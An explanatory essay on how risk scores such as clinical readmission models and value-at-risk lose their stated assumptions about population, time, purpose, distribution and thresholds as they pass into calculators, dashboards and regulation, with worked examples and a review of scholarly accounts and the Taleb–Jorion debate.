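# How Risk and Safety Metrics Lose Their Assumptions When They Become Practitioner Tools

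## What a risk score assumes

A risk score is a number, computed from data by a stated rule, that estimates the chance or size of a bad outcome. Doctors use risk scores to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack, lenders use them to estimate the chance that a borrower will stop paying, and banks use value-at-risk to estimate how much they could lose over a set period. Each score holds only for certain people or assets, over a certain period, and for a certain use. The people who build a score usually write these conditions down, but the people who act on it often have only the number, because it reaches them through a calculator, a dashboard or other software.

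### From a study to a screen

In an invented example, researchers at a large city hospital collect the records of 4,000 patients over 65 who went home after treatment for heart failure between 2011 and 2013. Of these, 960, or 24%, came back as emergencies within thirty days. The researchers want to know whom a nurse should visit at home in the first week. They fit a logistic regression, a standard equation that turns several facts about a person into a probability, using five facts that ward staff already record: age, admissions in the past year, kidney function, length of stay, and whether the patient lives alone. They judge that one useful visit is worth four needless ones, so they recommend a visit at any risk of 20% or more. They report all this in their paper, along with a margin of error and a page of limitations.

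A second team then rounds the weights in the score's equation to whole points so that a doctor can add them up on a ward round. A web developer turns the points into a page with five input boxes and a button. A company that sells hospital record systems builds the formula into its discharge screen, which fills in the boxes automatically. In 2026, a discharge coordinator at a small district hospital opens a patient's record and sees "40%" next to the word "HIGH" in red.

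Nobody along the way did anything unusual, but the coordinator's screen doesn't show that the 40% comes from patients over 65 with heart failure, at a hospital where 24 in 100 were readmitted. It also omits the dates of the data, the thirty-day window, the margin of error, the score's intended use (home visits), and the trade-off behind the label HIGH. A sensible coordinator might well take 40% as the chance of ever being readmitted, or use it to decide who stays in the hospital another night.

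A modelling assumption is a condition that must hold for a score to mean what its makers say it means. Packaging means turning a method into a practitioner tool, which gives users the result without their having to redo or read the analysis. Points tables, web pages and discharge screens are examples of practitioner tools.

Packaging a risk equation as a tool is useful because clinicians cannot easily apply an equation from a journal at the bedside. Some papers do not even print the equation. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a guide for researchers, cites a count by Reeve and colleagues in which 52% of published models for multiple sclerosis were unusable in practice because their papers gave no coefficients, tools or instructions. Simplification often begins in the original paper. *External validation of multivariable prediction models* (Collins, de Groot and colleagues, 2014) looked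 at 120 medical models and found that 62 had first appeared as simplified scores, whose makers had rounded the weights to whole numbers or just counted risk factors. Rounding reduces predictive accuracy somewhat, according to *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a literature review.

A real calculator, similar to the invented one, takes six facts about a patient who has had lung cancer surgery and returns the chance of death within 36 months. The accompanying article, *Development and internal validation of a machine-learning model for 3-year mortality*, warns that the sample may contain too many deaths and that the displayed probability should not be read as a risk for the wider population. A user who goes straight to the calculator's web page will see only as much of this warning as its makers included there.

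### Five kinds of assumption

The conditions missing from the coordinator's screen are of five kinds: statistical form, population, time, purpose, and the threshold for action. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a checklist for medical researchers, covers all five. It says that a paper on a prediction model should report the type of model and how it handles its inputs, the target population and setting, the dates of the data and the period of the prediction, the intended purpose and users, and how any threshold was chosen. A good paper therefore reports all five conditions, but the checklist places no duty on whoever builds the discharge screen.

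Statistical form is the shape of the rule. The invented equation multiplies the odds of return by the same factor for every earlier admission, the ninth as much as the first. That may be accurate enough for most patients but inaccurate for the few with nine admissions. The form also fixes what each input means, so users can misapply the equation without changing it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours. Clinicians in the study disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy, and the share of patients who reported taking it ranged from roughly 0% to 20% depending on the clinician.

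The population assumption is that new cases resemble the old ones, including in ways that the equation leaves out. Clinical calculators depend heavily on this assumption because they are easily passed from one hospital to another. In another ovarian study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other hospitals.

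A risk score predicts over a particular period, and a percentage means very little unless that period is stated. The score also relies on data from a particular time, but treatments, patients and record-keeping keep changing. Every prediction model therefore has what Van Calster and colleagues call an "expiration date", which is usually implicit.

A change of purpose is harder to notice, because the score stays the same while what a user can infer from it changes. Most medical risk scores come from records of people who were already receiving some kind of care, so the risks are risks under that care. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known case. Researchers had a model that predicted deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia, and they hoped to treat the low-risk patients at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk, probably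 because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

A calculator can make this mistake easier. PREDICT, a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk discussed by van Geloven and colleagues, has an input for blood pressure medication. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, with certain blood pressure and cholesterol readings, it gives a five-year risk of 15%. Changing only the medication input to "no" lowers the result to 11%. This is not a reason for her to stop the medication, because the 11% applies to a healthier group of people. People who take the medication are more likely to have been diagnosed with high blood pressure, and the model has no input for that diagnosis.

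The threshold for action is the score at which a user does something, and it contains a judgement about the costs of errors. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work through an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They express the cost of each possible result as the percentage of women who would die or suffer severe harm: 95 for a cancer that doctors miss, 15 for a cancer that they find and treat, 5 for a needless operation on a benign tumour, and 0 for a benign tumour that they leave alone. For a woman with risk *p*, intervening has an expected cost of 15*p* + 5(1 − *p*), and doing nothing has an expected cost of 95*p*. The two are equal when 80*p* = 5(1 − *p*), so that *p* is 5/85, or about 6%. Above that risk it is better to intervene. In general, if the probabilities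 are accurate and a correct decision to do nothing costs nothing,

threshold = harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + benefit of a true alarm).

The invented study's 20% comes from the same formula, with the harm of a needless visit set at 1 and the benefit of a useful one set at 4.

On the ADNEX data, a threshold of 31% produces the fewest mistakes. Choosing it for that reason means treating a missed cancer as no worse than a needless operation. At 6%, the model catches 98% of the cancers and wrongly flags 39% of the benign tumours; at 31%, it catches 88% and wrongly flags 15%. Which threshold is better can't be determined from the data alone, because it depends on what happens to the women who score above it. Wynants and colleagues point out that surgery would typically need a higher threshold than a scan.

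### Ranking and probability

A score can rank cases well and still assign them the wrong probabilities. Discrimination is how well a score ranks higher-risk cases above lower-risk ones, while calibration is how closely its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Both are different from the base rate, which is how common the outcome is among the cases being scored.

Suppose the district hospital uses the invented score on 100 patients. Because it sends its sickest patients to the city, 12 of the 100 come back, which is half the base rate of 24 in 100 in the original study.

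| Patients | Predicted risk | Predicted returns | Actual returns | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 4 | 2 | 5% |
| 30 | 20% | 6 | 3 | 10% |
| 20 | 40% | 8 | 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 60% | 6 | 3 | 30% |
| 100 | 24% (average) | 24 | 12 | 12% |

The score puts the four groups in the right order of risk, but every probability is twice what it should be. The usual measure of discrimination, the c statistic or AUC, is the chance that a random patient who came back had a higher score than a random patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Here it is 0.70. (It would be 1 only if every patient who came back had a higher score than every patient who did not.) Halving all the predictions would correct them but leave the AUC at 0.70, because the order would stay the same. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues,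 2024) gives a more extreme example. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would not change its AUC, but even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then fall below the threshold for major surgery.

The trouble starts when the coordinator's screen applies a cut-off of 20%. It marks 60 patients HIGH, of whom 10 come back. With correct probabilities it would mark 30, of whom 7 would come back. The nurse therefore makes 30 extra visits to people whose real risk is 10%. Three of them come back, so there are nine needless visits for each useful one, whereas the score's developers were willing to accept four.

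Something similar happened with two British scores for ten-year cardiovascular risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in a test on 2 million patients, QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776, so Framingham ranked people very slightly better. But Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2. Comparing total predicted events with total observed events is enough to catch this kind of error, but subtler ones need a check at each level of risk. Researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination.

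Calibration also tends to be the first property to deteriorate when a score is used in a new setting or gets older. EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues recount that, across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its c statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so anyone watching only that figure would have thought the score still worked well. Different types of model fitted to the same data can also have similar discrimination but different calibration. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, researchers fitted five types of model to predict deep vein thrombosis. The AUCs all lay between 0.81 and 0.84, yet one type overestimated the risk over part of the range, another underestimated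 it, and the same patient could get quite different probabilities.

### When a lost assumption matters

Every model leaves things out, so a user who insisted that all its assumptions be literally true could not use any model. In *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, the philosopher Mäki argues that an assumption that looks false often stands in for a different claim that may be true: that the thing left out makes too little difference to matter, given the purpose and the audience. Mäki adds that a model cannot specify how it relates to the world. Someone has to explain that in a commentary, which tends to be lost when the model is packaged as a tool.

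So a lost assumption is not yet a harmful one. An assumption is material if it is false in the new use, if the number is sensitive to it, and if the decision would change. All three must hold. (US bank regulators use the word differently. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which dates from April 2026, materiality belongs to a whole model and depends on how much business rests on it and what it is for. The guidance does recognise the underlying problem, that a sound model with accurate outputs can still be high-risk if somebody misapplies it.)

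The assumption about the base rate is false at the district hospital, and it doubles the score. This changes who gets a visit only among the thirty patients with a score of 20%. Whether or not the scores are corrected, the forty patients with lower scores get no visit and the thirty with higher scores get one.

The score also assumes that poor kidney function or an extra admission raises the risk by as much in the district as in the city. This assumption may go unnoticed because it is true. The coordinator has no way of knowing that it is, but there is some reason to believe it. *Validation of prediction models* studied hospital patients with heart failure and found that the effects of the predictors hardly varied between hospitals or over time, while the baseline risk varied substantially.

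The same error is harmless when the coordinator only needs to rank patients. The district hospital has one nurse, who can visit ten patients in every hundred, so the coordinator sorts the list by score and sends the nurse to the top ten. The base-rate assumption is still false and missing from the screen, and the percentages are still double what they should be, but the nurse visits the same ten patients as with the right numbers.

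The assumption remains unimportant only while the coordinator uses the score only to rank patients. If the hospital hires more nurses and goes back to visiting everyone marked HIGH, or if the coordinator tells a patient that the chance of coming back is 60%, the assumption matters, but the screen looks the same. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, suspected a similar change in economists' claims. Under criticism, the claim that some factor has a negligible effect can turn into a limit on where the theory applies, and people who do not distinguish the two claims will miss the change.

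## Why qualifications drop away as a number is passed on

The 40% on the coordinator's screen lost its conditions without anyone lying or making an obvious mistake. Scholars of management, science and weapons have each tried to explain why a figure looks more certain as it moves away from the people who produced it. They variously attribute this to the person who passes the figure on, the people who build on it, and those who depend on it.

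### Senders, builders and users

March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, first published in 1958, used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on the inference instead of the evidence. In a survey, for example, clerks edit questionnaires step by step into a printed table. Readers of the table can no longer judge for themselves whether it is right. They can only decide whether to trust the office that sent it, which gives that office a good deal of influence. March and Simon also expected organisations to rely more on official figures the more their parts had to coordinate. They offered these as ideas for research rather than findings. Bromiley, Koumakhov and colleagues (2019), in *The Challenges of March and Simon's Organizations*, count 206 variables and several hundred proposed relations in the book.

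In the hospital example, the city researchers left out most of the uncertainty when they turned 4,000 records into an equation. A margin of error would restore only a little of it, because "35% to 45%" omits the same conditions as "40%".

The sociologist Bruno Latour examined what other people do with a statement after its author makes it. One example in his *Science in Action* (1987) is the claim that new Soviet missiles are accurate to 100 metres. One speaker treats this as settled and concludes that the United States needs a new missile system. Another traces it to a dying spy, who had heard in bars that some officers thought that some of the missiles, in ideal test conditions, might be accurate to somewhere between 100 and 1,000 metres. Latour made up the spy, but the story shows what "100 metres" can leave out: which missiles were meant, under what conditions, who made the estimate,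 and that 100 metres was the most alarming end of a range.

Latour calls the phrases that people put around a statement modalities. Positive modalities lead the listener away from how the statement came about and towards what follows from it, while negative ones lead back to its origins. If later users keep adding positive modalities, the statement loses detail. In Latour's example, the biologist Roger Guillemin and colleagues publish a five-page paper on GRF, a substance that makes the body release growth hormone. Later papers reduce the five pages to one sentence that gives GRF's chemical sequence. Then they drop Guillemin's name, and then the sequence. Eventually a laboratory reports only that it injected some mice with "synthetic GRF", and students take a vial of it off a shelf. The statement has become part of an instrument, as a risk equation does when somebody builds it into a discharge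 screen.

GRF, however, has the same sequence in every laboratory, so a student loses very little by not knowing who found it or where, but a patient with a score of 40% does not have the same risk in every hospital. Latour's account leaves little room for this difference because it makes a statement's status depend on what later users do with it. If they all accept a distorted version, then "it is a fact and not a deformation", however much the author protests. But even if everyone at the district hospital accepted the 40%, half as many patients as predicted would still come back.

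The third explanation is that doubt about a number varies with distance from the people who produced it. MacKenzie (1990), in *Inventing Accuracy*, studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how much judgement had gone into them, and were uncertain. Outsiders who distrusted the whole enterprise or preferred a different weapon were also uncertain. The people with the fewest doubts were between these groups. They were committed to the missile programme and used its figures, but did not produce them. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the producers therefore dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, presents the graph as a schematic pattern suggested by several pieces of research, so it does not measure how deep the dip is or where it begins.

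The coordinator is probably in the trough, along with the company that sells the discharge screen. If March and Simon were right, sending more of the evidence along with the number should help, but the people in MacKenzie's trough are the least likely to look at it.

### From conditional scores to bare numbers

Together these accounts suggest a short argument:

1. Every risk score holds only under certain conditions.
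2. The people who use the score cannot check those conditions, or do not need to.
3. Organisations want one number.
4. So the conditions drop away, unless something carries them along with the number.

Every score is conditional, almost by definition. A plain count, such as 960 readmissions among 4,000 patients, needs hardly any conditions, but the 24% rate becomes conditional once someone applies it to the next patient. This alone doesn't show that losing the conditions does harm, because they may all still be true in the new use.

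Users often lack the information they need to check a number. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff points out in *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that decision-makers must guess how strong the evidence is unless somebody tells them. But users can be surprisingly good at checking when a number costs them money. In the late 1970s, the clearinghouse for American stock options, which guarantees that both sides of a trade get what the contract promises, charged traders a deposit against possible losses. One of its former executives recalled that traders came in with graphs and numbers to prove that their deposits were too high (Millo and MacKenzie, 2007, *Building a Boundary Object*). They had no similar reason to complain about a deposit that was too low. Users who check only the numbers they dislike will miss some errors, including dangerous ones.

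Whether an organisation wants a single number seems to depend on its size and its task. Millo and MacKenzie describe how options firms in the late 1970s prepared for a day's trading. A computer compared market prices with calculated ones and gave ranges in which to buy or sell, which the firm discussed alongside other information without insisting on a single figure. The largest firms, however, came to hold thousands of positions on four or five exchanges, and assessing the risk of each one separately gave far too many answers. They began to ask instead what would happen to the whole portfolio if the market moved by, say, 10%, and added up the results. The clearinghouse had a more basic need for one number, because it had to collect a definite sum of money every morning.

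The people who supply the numbers sometimes leave out the qualifications themselves. According to Fischhoff, some experts keep their uncertainty to themselves because they feel that spelling it out would convey more precision than they have. *Lure of incredible certitude*, by the economist Charles Manski, describes a similar habit in policy analysis, where exact predictions are routine and expressions of uncertainty are rare. Manski uses the term "conventional certitude" for a prediction that people generally accept as true but that may not be.

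Dropping the conditions may even make a number more convincing. Millo and MacKenzie imagine a portfolio manager who believes that her software's figures are valid only in the circumstances that produced them. She would find them hard to trust, and would have more faith in figures that she could compare with everyone else's. This is plausible, but the manager is hypothetical, and a careful one might well trust software more if it showed her when its figures didn't apply.

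The premises explain why conditions tend to drop away, but they don't show that this must happen. For example, weather forecasters give the public a probability of rain, although Fischhoff notes that some would still rather reveal less about how much they know. Disputes can also bring lost conditions back, since anyone who wants to challenge a figure has a reason to find out where it came from.

Another possibility is to make the conditions true in the new place. Latour observes that people who use a map usually compare it with road signs, which somebody put up to match the map, rather than with the landscape. A group of hospitals could do the same for a risk score by training every ward to record "lives alone" the way the original study did. That assumption would then hold, even though the coordinator would still know nothing about it. But training would not give the district hospital the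 city's base rate.

### The case for an inaccurate number

All this assumes that a number is less useful without its conditions. The best reason to doubt this comes from *The usefulness of inaccurate models* (Millo and MacKenzie, 2009), which argues that modern financial risk management has succeeded mainly because it is useful for communication and organisation, and less because it is accurate. If this is right, a number can be useful even when many of its assumptions are false.

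Their evidence is a history of the American options market, which they compiled from interviews and documents. An option is a right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price by a certain date. The first organised exchange for stock options opened in Chicago in April 1973, a few weeks before the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published their model of what an option should cost. The model assumes, among other things, that share prices follow a lognormal distribution, which makes very large moves extremely rare.

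In 1975 Black began selling weekly sheets of calculated prices, which traders carried around the exchange floor. Trading firms later put the model into programs that simulated the effect of a market move on everything they held. The clearinghouse then adopted the same approach for its deposits. It calculated the most a trader's holdings might lose in a day and charged that amount.

The two sides meant different things by risk. Traders worried about prices moving against them, and the clearinghouse worried about traders who could not pay. They still disagreed about how risky particular holdings were, but they now agreed on how to measure the risk, which made it easier to argue about. Millo and MacKenzie call such a system a boundary object, a sociological term for something that different groups can use together while understanding it differently.

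On 19 October 1987, share prices in New York fell by 21%. Price moves that the model predicted would happen once every few decades happened several times a day. Over the next few days, the programs got prices and volatility wrong, and dozens of brokerage firms went bankrupt.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, had not yet approved the model for its own rule on how much capital brokers must set aside to protect their customers. That rule assigned fixed levels of risk to different types of holding. In 1990 and 1991, the SEC compared this method with the clearinghouse's program, known as TIMS. The program predicted actual daily gains and losses more closely, but markets were fairly calm at the time, so the test showed little about how it would perform in a crash. The SEC official who led the work understood this. The official told Millo and MacKenzie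 that brokers need little capital from day to day, and that the amount set by TIMS would fall short in times of stress: "So the model is always wrong!" The SEC still allowed brokers to use TIMS in 1994 and gave it final approval in 1997.

The clearinghouse had developed a version of TIMS with a distribution that assigns extreme moves a much higher probability, and used it to set its own deposits. As of late 2002, the SEC's capital requirement still relied on the older assumption.

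The SEC's test supports the thesis less than it seems to, because TIMS was more accurate in ordinary markets than the method it replaced, and the SEC could have approved it partly for that reason. Stronger evidence is that the SEC kept the old distribution for years after the clearinghouse had found one that allowed for crashes. But this is the history of one market, in which the exchange and the model developed together, and Millo and MacKenzie say that it cannot show on its own whether other risk systems spread the same way.

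Their finding is a reason to accept some inaccuracy. Traders and a clearinghouse that have to settle on a deposit every morning can use a figure that both know to be rough, just as people in one time zone can keep appointments although clock noon is not quite solar noon. It also shows that people may keep using an assumption they know is false. The SEC's staff knew what was wrong with the model, and they had an argument for why it didn't matter. The capital rule was meant to protect customers whose brokers had exposed them to risks they had not chosen, not to prevent the losses that even cautious investments suffer in a crash.

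I find this defence less convincing because the same official also said that brokers need the capital only in times of stress.

If that is so, the assumption about extreme moves matters because it is false in a crash and lowers the number, leaving brokers with too little capital on the days when their customers need it. Firms can also agree on a figure without knowing how much they could lose. The SEC's team knew the limits of TIMS because they had tested it, but a broker who saw only an approved number might not. When nearly every large firm relies on the same model, those firms are all likely to be wrong on the same day.

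### Goodhart's law, error and manipulation

Numbers can mislead people for other reasons, and the remedies differ. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to become unreliable once people treat it as a target, because they work on the measure instead of what it stands for. If the district hospital rewarded wards for low average scores, staff might stop recording earlier admissions. But the score was already twice as high as it should have been before anyone had a reason to influence it. A useful test is whether the number would still be wrong if nobody had changed their behaviour because of it.

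The SEC's old capital rule is hard to classify by this test. It relied on staff being able to break any portfolio down into a list of standard types, but traders kept coming up with combinations of options that were not on the list. Whatever the SEC did, the official recalled, "there would be another one". If traders designed these combinations to reduce the capital they had to set aside, this was an example of Goodhart's law. If they would have designed them anyway, the rule's assumption had simply stopped being true. Millo and MacKenzie describe traders who wanted both an advantage over their competitors and lower charges, so both explanations are probably partly right.

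A plain error, such as a mistyped weight or a bug, is a failure to follow the rule, and someone can correct it without changing the assumptions. During the 1987 crash, a few computer systems showed prices for call options, which are rights to buy a share, that were higher than the market price of the share. Millo and MacKenzie attribute this to the interaction between the programs and live traders, though it looks like a bug, since it makes no sense to pay more for the right to buy a share than for the share. Perhaps share prices were falling faster than the programs received them. A program using a price a few minutes old would have worked as its developers intended, and on most days the delay would have been harmless. In that case the fault was the assumption that prices hardly move while the program is running, which nobody had needed to think about before.

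Manipulation means knowing that a condition matters and concealing it to get the decision one wants. It can be hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. Rowe, Shields and Birnberg (2012), in *Hardening soft accounting information*, studied how people "harden" soft figures, whose quality their colleagues disagree about, by making them persuasive enough to support plans for change. People who harden a figure want a particular outcome, but they may believe the figure and win their colleagues over honestly. A manager who sees only the result cannot tell whether the colleagues resolved their doubts or just stopped mentioning them. The motive behind the value-at-risk model that JPMorgan adopted shortly before its "London Whale" losses in 2012 is similarly uncertain.

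## Value-at-risk: assumptions about losses and time

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $2 million, it should lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred, which is two or three days a year. VaR does not measure how much more the bank could lose on those days. The definition also does not specify a method of calculation, so two banks with the same holdings can report different figures for 99% VaR.

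### The RiskMetrics method

In October 1994 the American bank J.P. Morgan published the method it used itself, RiskMetrics, as a fifty-page document with a free set of market data. Banks had few common standards for measuring risk at the time, and RiskMetrics became the benchmark. Customers wanted something easier to use, so the bank developed a software product, and in 1998 it spun off the whole group as a separate company. Mina and Xiao (2001), in *Return to RiskMetrics*, the company's restatement of the method, put the number of printed copies of the various editions at about 100,000. People were also downloading over 1,000 electronic copies a month, and the data over 6,000 times a month. (This doesn't show that most users skipped the manual, since a regular user needs fresh data all the time and the manual only once.)

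The method rests on two assumptions. One is that returns, meaning the proportional changes in prices from day to day, follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, given how volatile the market currently is. The other is that the best estimate of current volatility is an average of past squared returns in which recent days count most. Over a single day the average return is close to zero, so the average squared return is close to the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation σ. For daily data, J.P. Morgan updated the variance like this:

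tomorrow's σ² = 0.94 × today's σ² + 0.06 × (today's return)²

Today's return therefore has a weight of 6%, yesterday's 5.6%, the day before's 5.3%, and so on. The last 75 trading days have 99% of the total weight, so a crash five months ago has almost no effect on the estimate.

A normally distributed result falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its average 1% of the time, so the 99% VaR is 2.33σ. For a portfolio, the same kind of weighted average measures how different prices move together, which gives the standard deviation of the whole portfolio. This method works only if the portfolio's value moves in proportion to prices. An option's value does not, so for options RiskMetrics also offered a slower method that simulates many possible price changes.

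Its makers stated these assumptions openly. Mina and Xiao write that users can know where a model will perform well only if they understand its foundation, including which assumptions were made for convenience. They say the industry had learned from experience that "a single risk statistic derived from a single model is inadequate", and they recommend stress tests and simulations from past prices as necessary complements. The copyright page has a blunter warning that the methodology "should not be relied upon to predict future market movements". Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every use of VaR, so a risk manager could reasonably read it as a legal precaution.

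Mina and Xiao also complain that practitioners had come to treat VaR, RiskMetrics and the shortcut for proportional portfolios as the same thing. But VaR is a point on a distribution of losses, RiskMetrics is a model of that distribution, and the shortcut is one way of doing the arithmetic. Showing that the shortcut fails for options therefore does not show that VaR fails for them.

### A worked example

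Suppose a portfolio has a daily standard deviation of $1 million. Its one-day 99% VaR is then $2.33 million. To calculate this, the risk manager assumes that the volatility estimate is right for tomorrow, that the normal distribution describes rare losses as well as ordinary ones, and that the holdings will stay the same for a day.

The bank may need more than a day to sell. If daily returns are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation over ten days is √10, or 3.16, times the daily one, and the ten-day VaR is $7.36 million. This square-root-of-time rule adds the assumptions that volatility stays constant for ten days and that a bad day does not make another one more likely. If each day's return had a correlation of just 0.2 with the previous day's, and no other dependence on earlier returns, the ten-day figure would be $8.82 million.

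The normal distribution is a stronger assumption. A Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped, but its fatter tails make extreme results more common. The table gives the one-day figures for both distributions, each with a standard deviation of $1 million.

| Measure | Normal | Student t |
|---|---|---|
| 95% VaR | $1.64m | $1.51m |
| 99% VaR | $2.33m | $2.65m |
| 99.9% VaR | $3.09m | $5.07m |
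| Average loss on the worst 1% of days | $2.67m | $3.69m |

The fat-tailed portfolio's VaR is 14% higher at the 99% level and 64% higher at 99.9%. At 95%, however, it is lower, because more of the portfolio's variance comes from extreme days and less from ordinary ones. A bank that tested its normal model at the 95% level would see fewer large losses than expected and might well conclude that the model was too cautious.

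### Capital rules and annual reports

In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and supervisors, agreed to let banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they needed against market losses. The option took effect at the end of 1997. The rules required a ten-day 99% VaR estimated from at least a year of data, and let banks use the square-root rule to get the ten-day figure. A bank had to hold the larger of two amounts: the previous day's VaR, or at least three times its average VaR over the past 60 trading days. If the VaR in the example stayed at $7.36 million, the capital charge would be $22.1 million.

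The committee included the multiplier because it expected the models to have weaknesses. Three is about the right size to correct for one of them, the assumption that losses follow a normal distribution. For any symmetric distribution, Chebyshev's inequality implies that the chance of a loss more than *k* standard deviations from the average is at most 1/(2*k*²). Setting this to 1% gives a *k* of 7.07, which is 3.04 times the normal distribution's 2.33. A multiplier of three therefore protects against almost any symmetric distribution, as long as the standard deviation is correct. It gives much less protection when the standard deviation comes from a calm year and the next year is volatile.

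Supervisors checked the models by backtesting, or comparing past predictions with actual results. They counted exceptions, the days in the past 250 on which the loss exceeded the one-day VaR. A correct 99% model should have two or three. Up to four exceptions had no consequences, five to nine raised the multiplier in steps, and ten or more raised it to four.

This test is simple but weak. A correct model has five or more exceptions in about 11% of years. If a model's VaR is so low that losses exceed it twice as often as they should, the model still has four or fewer exceptions in about 44% of years. The fat-tailed portfolio from the table, with its VaR calculated from the bell curve, would pass in about two years out of three. The test also ignores the size of losses, so a loss of $2.4 million and one of $200 million each count as one exception.

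Some critics questioned a different assumption, that a bank can sell without moving the market. When prices fall, VaR rises, and banks that are short of capital may have to sell, which pushes prices down further. *VAR “not to blame” for 1998 crisis, says leading academic* (2002) reports a test of this idea by the finance professor Philippe Jorion, who found no evidence that VaR-based capital charges had destabilised markets in 1998. The 60-day average makes the charges move slowly. This is a good defence of the capital rules, but the limits banks set for their own traders usually depend on the latest VaR and can force sales much sooner.

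VaR reached investors at about the same time. In January 1997 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted rules that required financial firms, and other companies with a market value above $2.5 billion, to publish measures of their market risk. VaR was one of the permitted formats. GlobalCapital's *VAR* called it the leading candidate for reducing the risks of many assets to one number, so people could compare traders, portfolios and whole companies.

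JPMorgan Chase's annual report for 2011 gave a 95% VaR and stated its main assumption nearby, that price changes over the past twelve months represented what might happen in the immediate future. But *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites the bank's lead examiner as saying that the figure was really the average loss on the worst 33 of the previous 264 days. The annual report mentioned a tail-loss method that "approximates a 95% confidence level" but did not give these numbers.

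The worst 33 days are 12.5% of the total. In a normal distribution, the average loss in the worst 12.5% of cases is 1.65 standard deviations, almost exactly the 95% VaR, so the method works if losses are normally distributed. With the fat-tailed distribution, it would give 1.62 standard deviations, while the true 95% VaR is 1.51. That error is small and overstates the VaR, but an investor comparing two banks' figures would have had no reason to suspect it.

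### The dispute between Taleb and Jorion

By then VaR had a fierce critic in Nassim Taleb, an options trader, who attacked it in an interview with the magazine *Derivatives Strategy*. Jorion, who had written a textbook on VaR, defended it, and Taleb replied. In *Against Value-at-Risk*, Taleb (1997) wrote that the two agreed on many points, but Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods, while Taleb wanted banks to stop using it.

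Taleb mainly argued that nobody knew how to measure the probability of rare events, particularly for portfolios of many securities. VaR at high confidence levels depends heavily on the choice of model, and this dependence grows with each security added. In portfolios of 75 securities, Taleb had often seen moves of seven or more standard deviations in quiet markets. Under a normal distribution, a one-day loss of that size should happen about once in three billion years. Since such moves kept happening, it was sensible to conclude that the model was wrong. Taleb wanted risk managers to list crisis scenarios and the loss in each instead, without assigning probabilities.

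Jorion's *Risk2* (1996) sets out how to measure and reduce the estimation error in VaR, and still calls VaR "an indispensable tool". In the 1997 exchange, Jorion argued that one can estimate daily volatility much more precisely than daily returns. This is right for a normal distribution. With 250 days of data, the standard error of the estimated volatility is about 4.5% of its value, so the $2.33 million in the example is uncertain by about $100,000. The average daily return is so small compared with the daily ups and downs that a year of data may not show whether it is positive.

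That precision depends on the bell curve too. The error in an estimate of variance depends on the average fourth power of returns, which is infinite for the Student t distribution in the table, so the formula cannot give a margin of error. Taleb objected that volatility was itself far too volatile to forecast, and would otherwise have accepted VaR. He and Jorion were indirectly disagreeing about the same assumption, because Jorion's margin of error accounts for having too little data but not for having the wrong distribution.

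Taleb and VaR's defenders also disagreed about what it was for. Taleb quoted the definition in Jorion's textbook, which says that VaR summarises the "expected maximum loss (or worst loss)" over a period, within a given confidence interval. The confidence interval is essential to the definition, because a bank should expect to lose more than this "maximum" several times a year. Defenders thought a rough figure was better than none, and said that VaR would have prevented disasters such as the bankruptcy of Orange County, California, in 1994. Taleb replied that Orange County had borrowed too much, which a clerk could have found with an abacus. He thought a risk manager's job was to make sure that the firm survived, and that a number that was right on average did not do that. He also expected bankers to cite VaR after a disaster as evidence that they had been careful and that nobody could have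 foreseen it.

Taleb makes the stronger case about rare losses, but the proposed remedy, a list of scenarios without probabilities, is harder to defend. A bank can't tell from such a list which scenarios to hold capital against, and the list can omit the one that matters as easily as a model can. Much of Taleb's evidence also counts against the bell curve rather than VaR, which a bank can calculate just as well from a fat-tailed distribution. Taleb replied that fattening the tails after each crash prepares a bank only for a repeat of that crash.

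In August 2007, David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, offered something like the alibi. After heavy losses in the bank's hedge funds, he told the *Financial Times* that it had seen moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Under a normal distribution, one such day should occur about once in 10¹³⁵ years. Under the fat-tailed Student t distribution in the table, the wait is far shorter, but at about 2,100 years it is still too long to explain several such days in one month.

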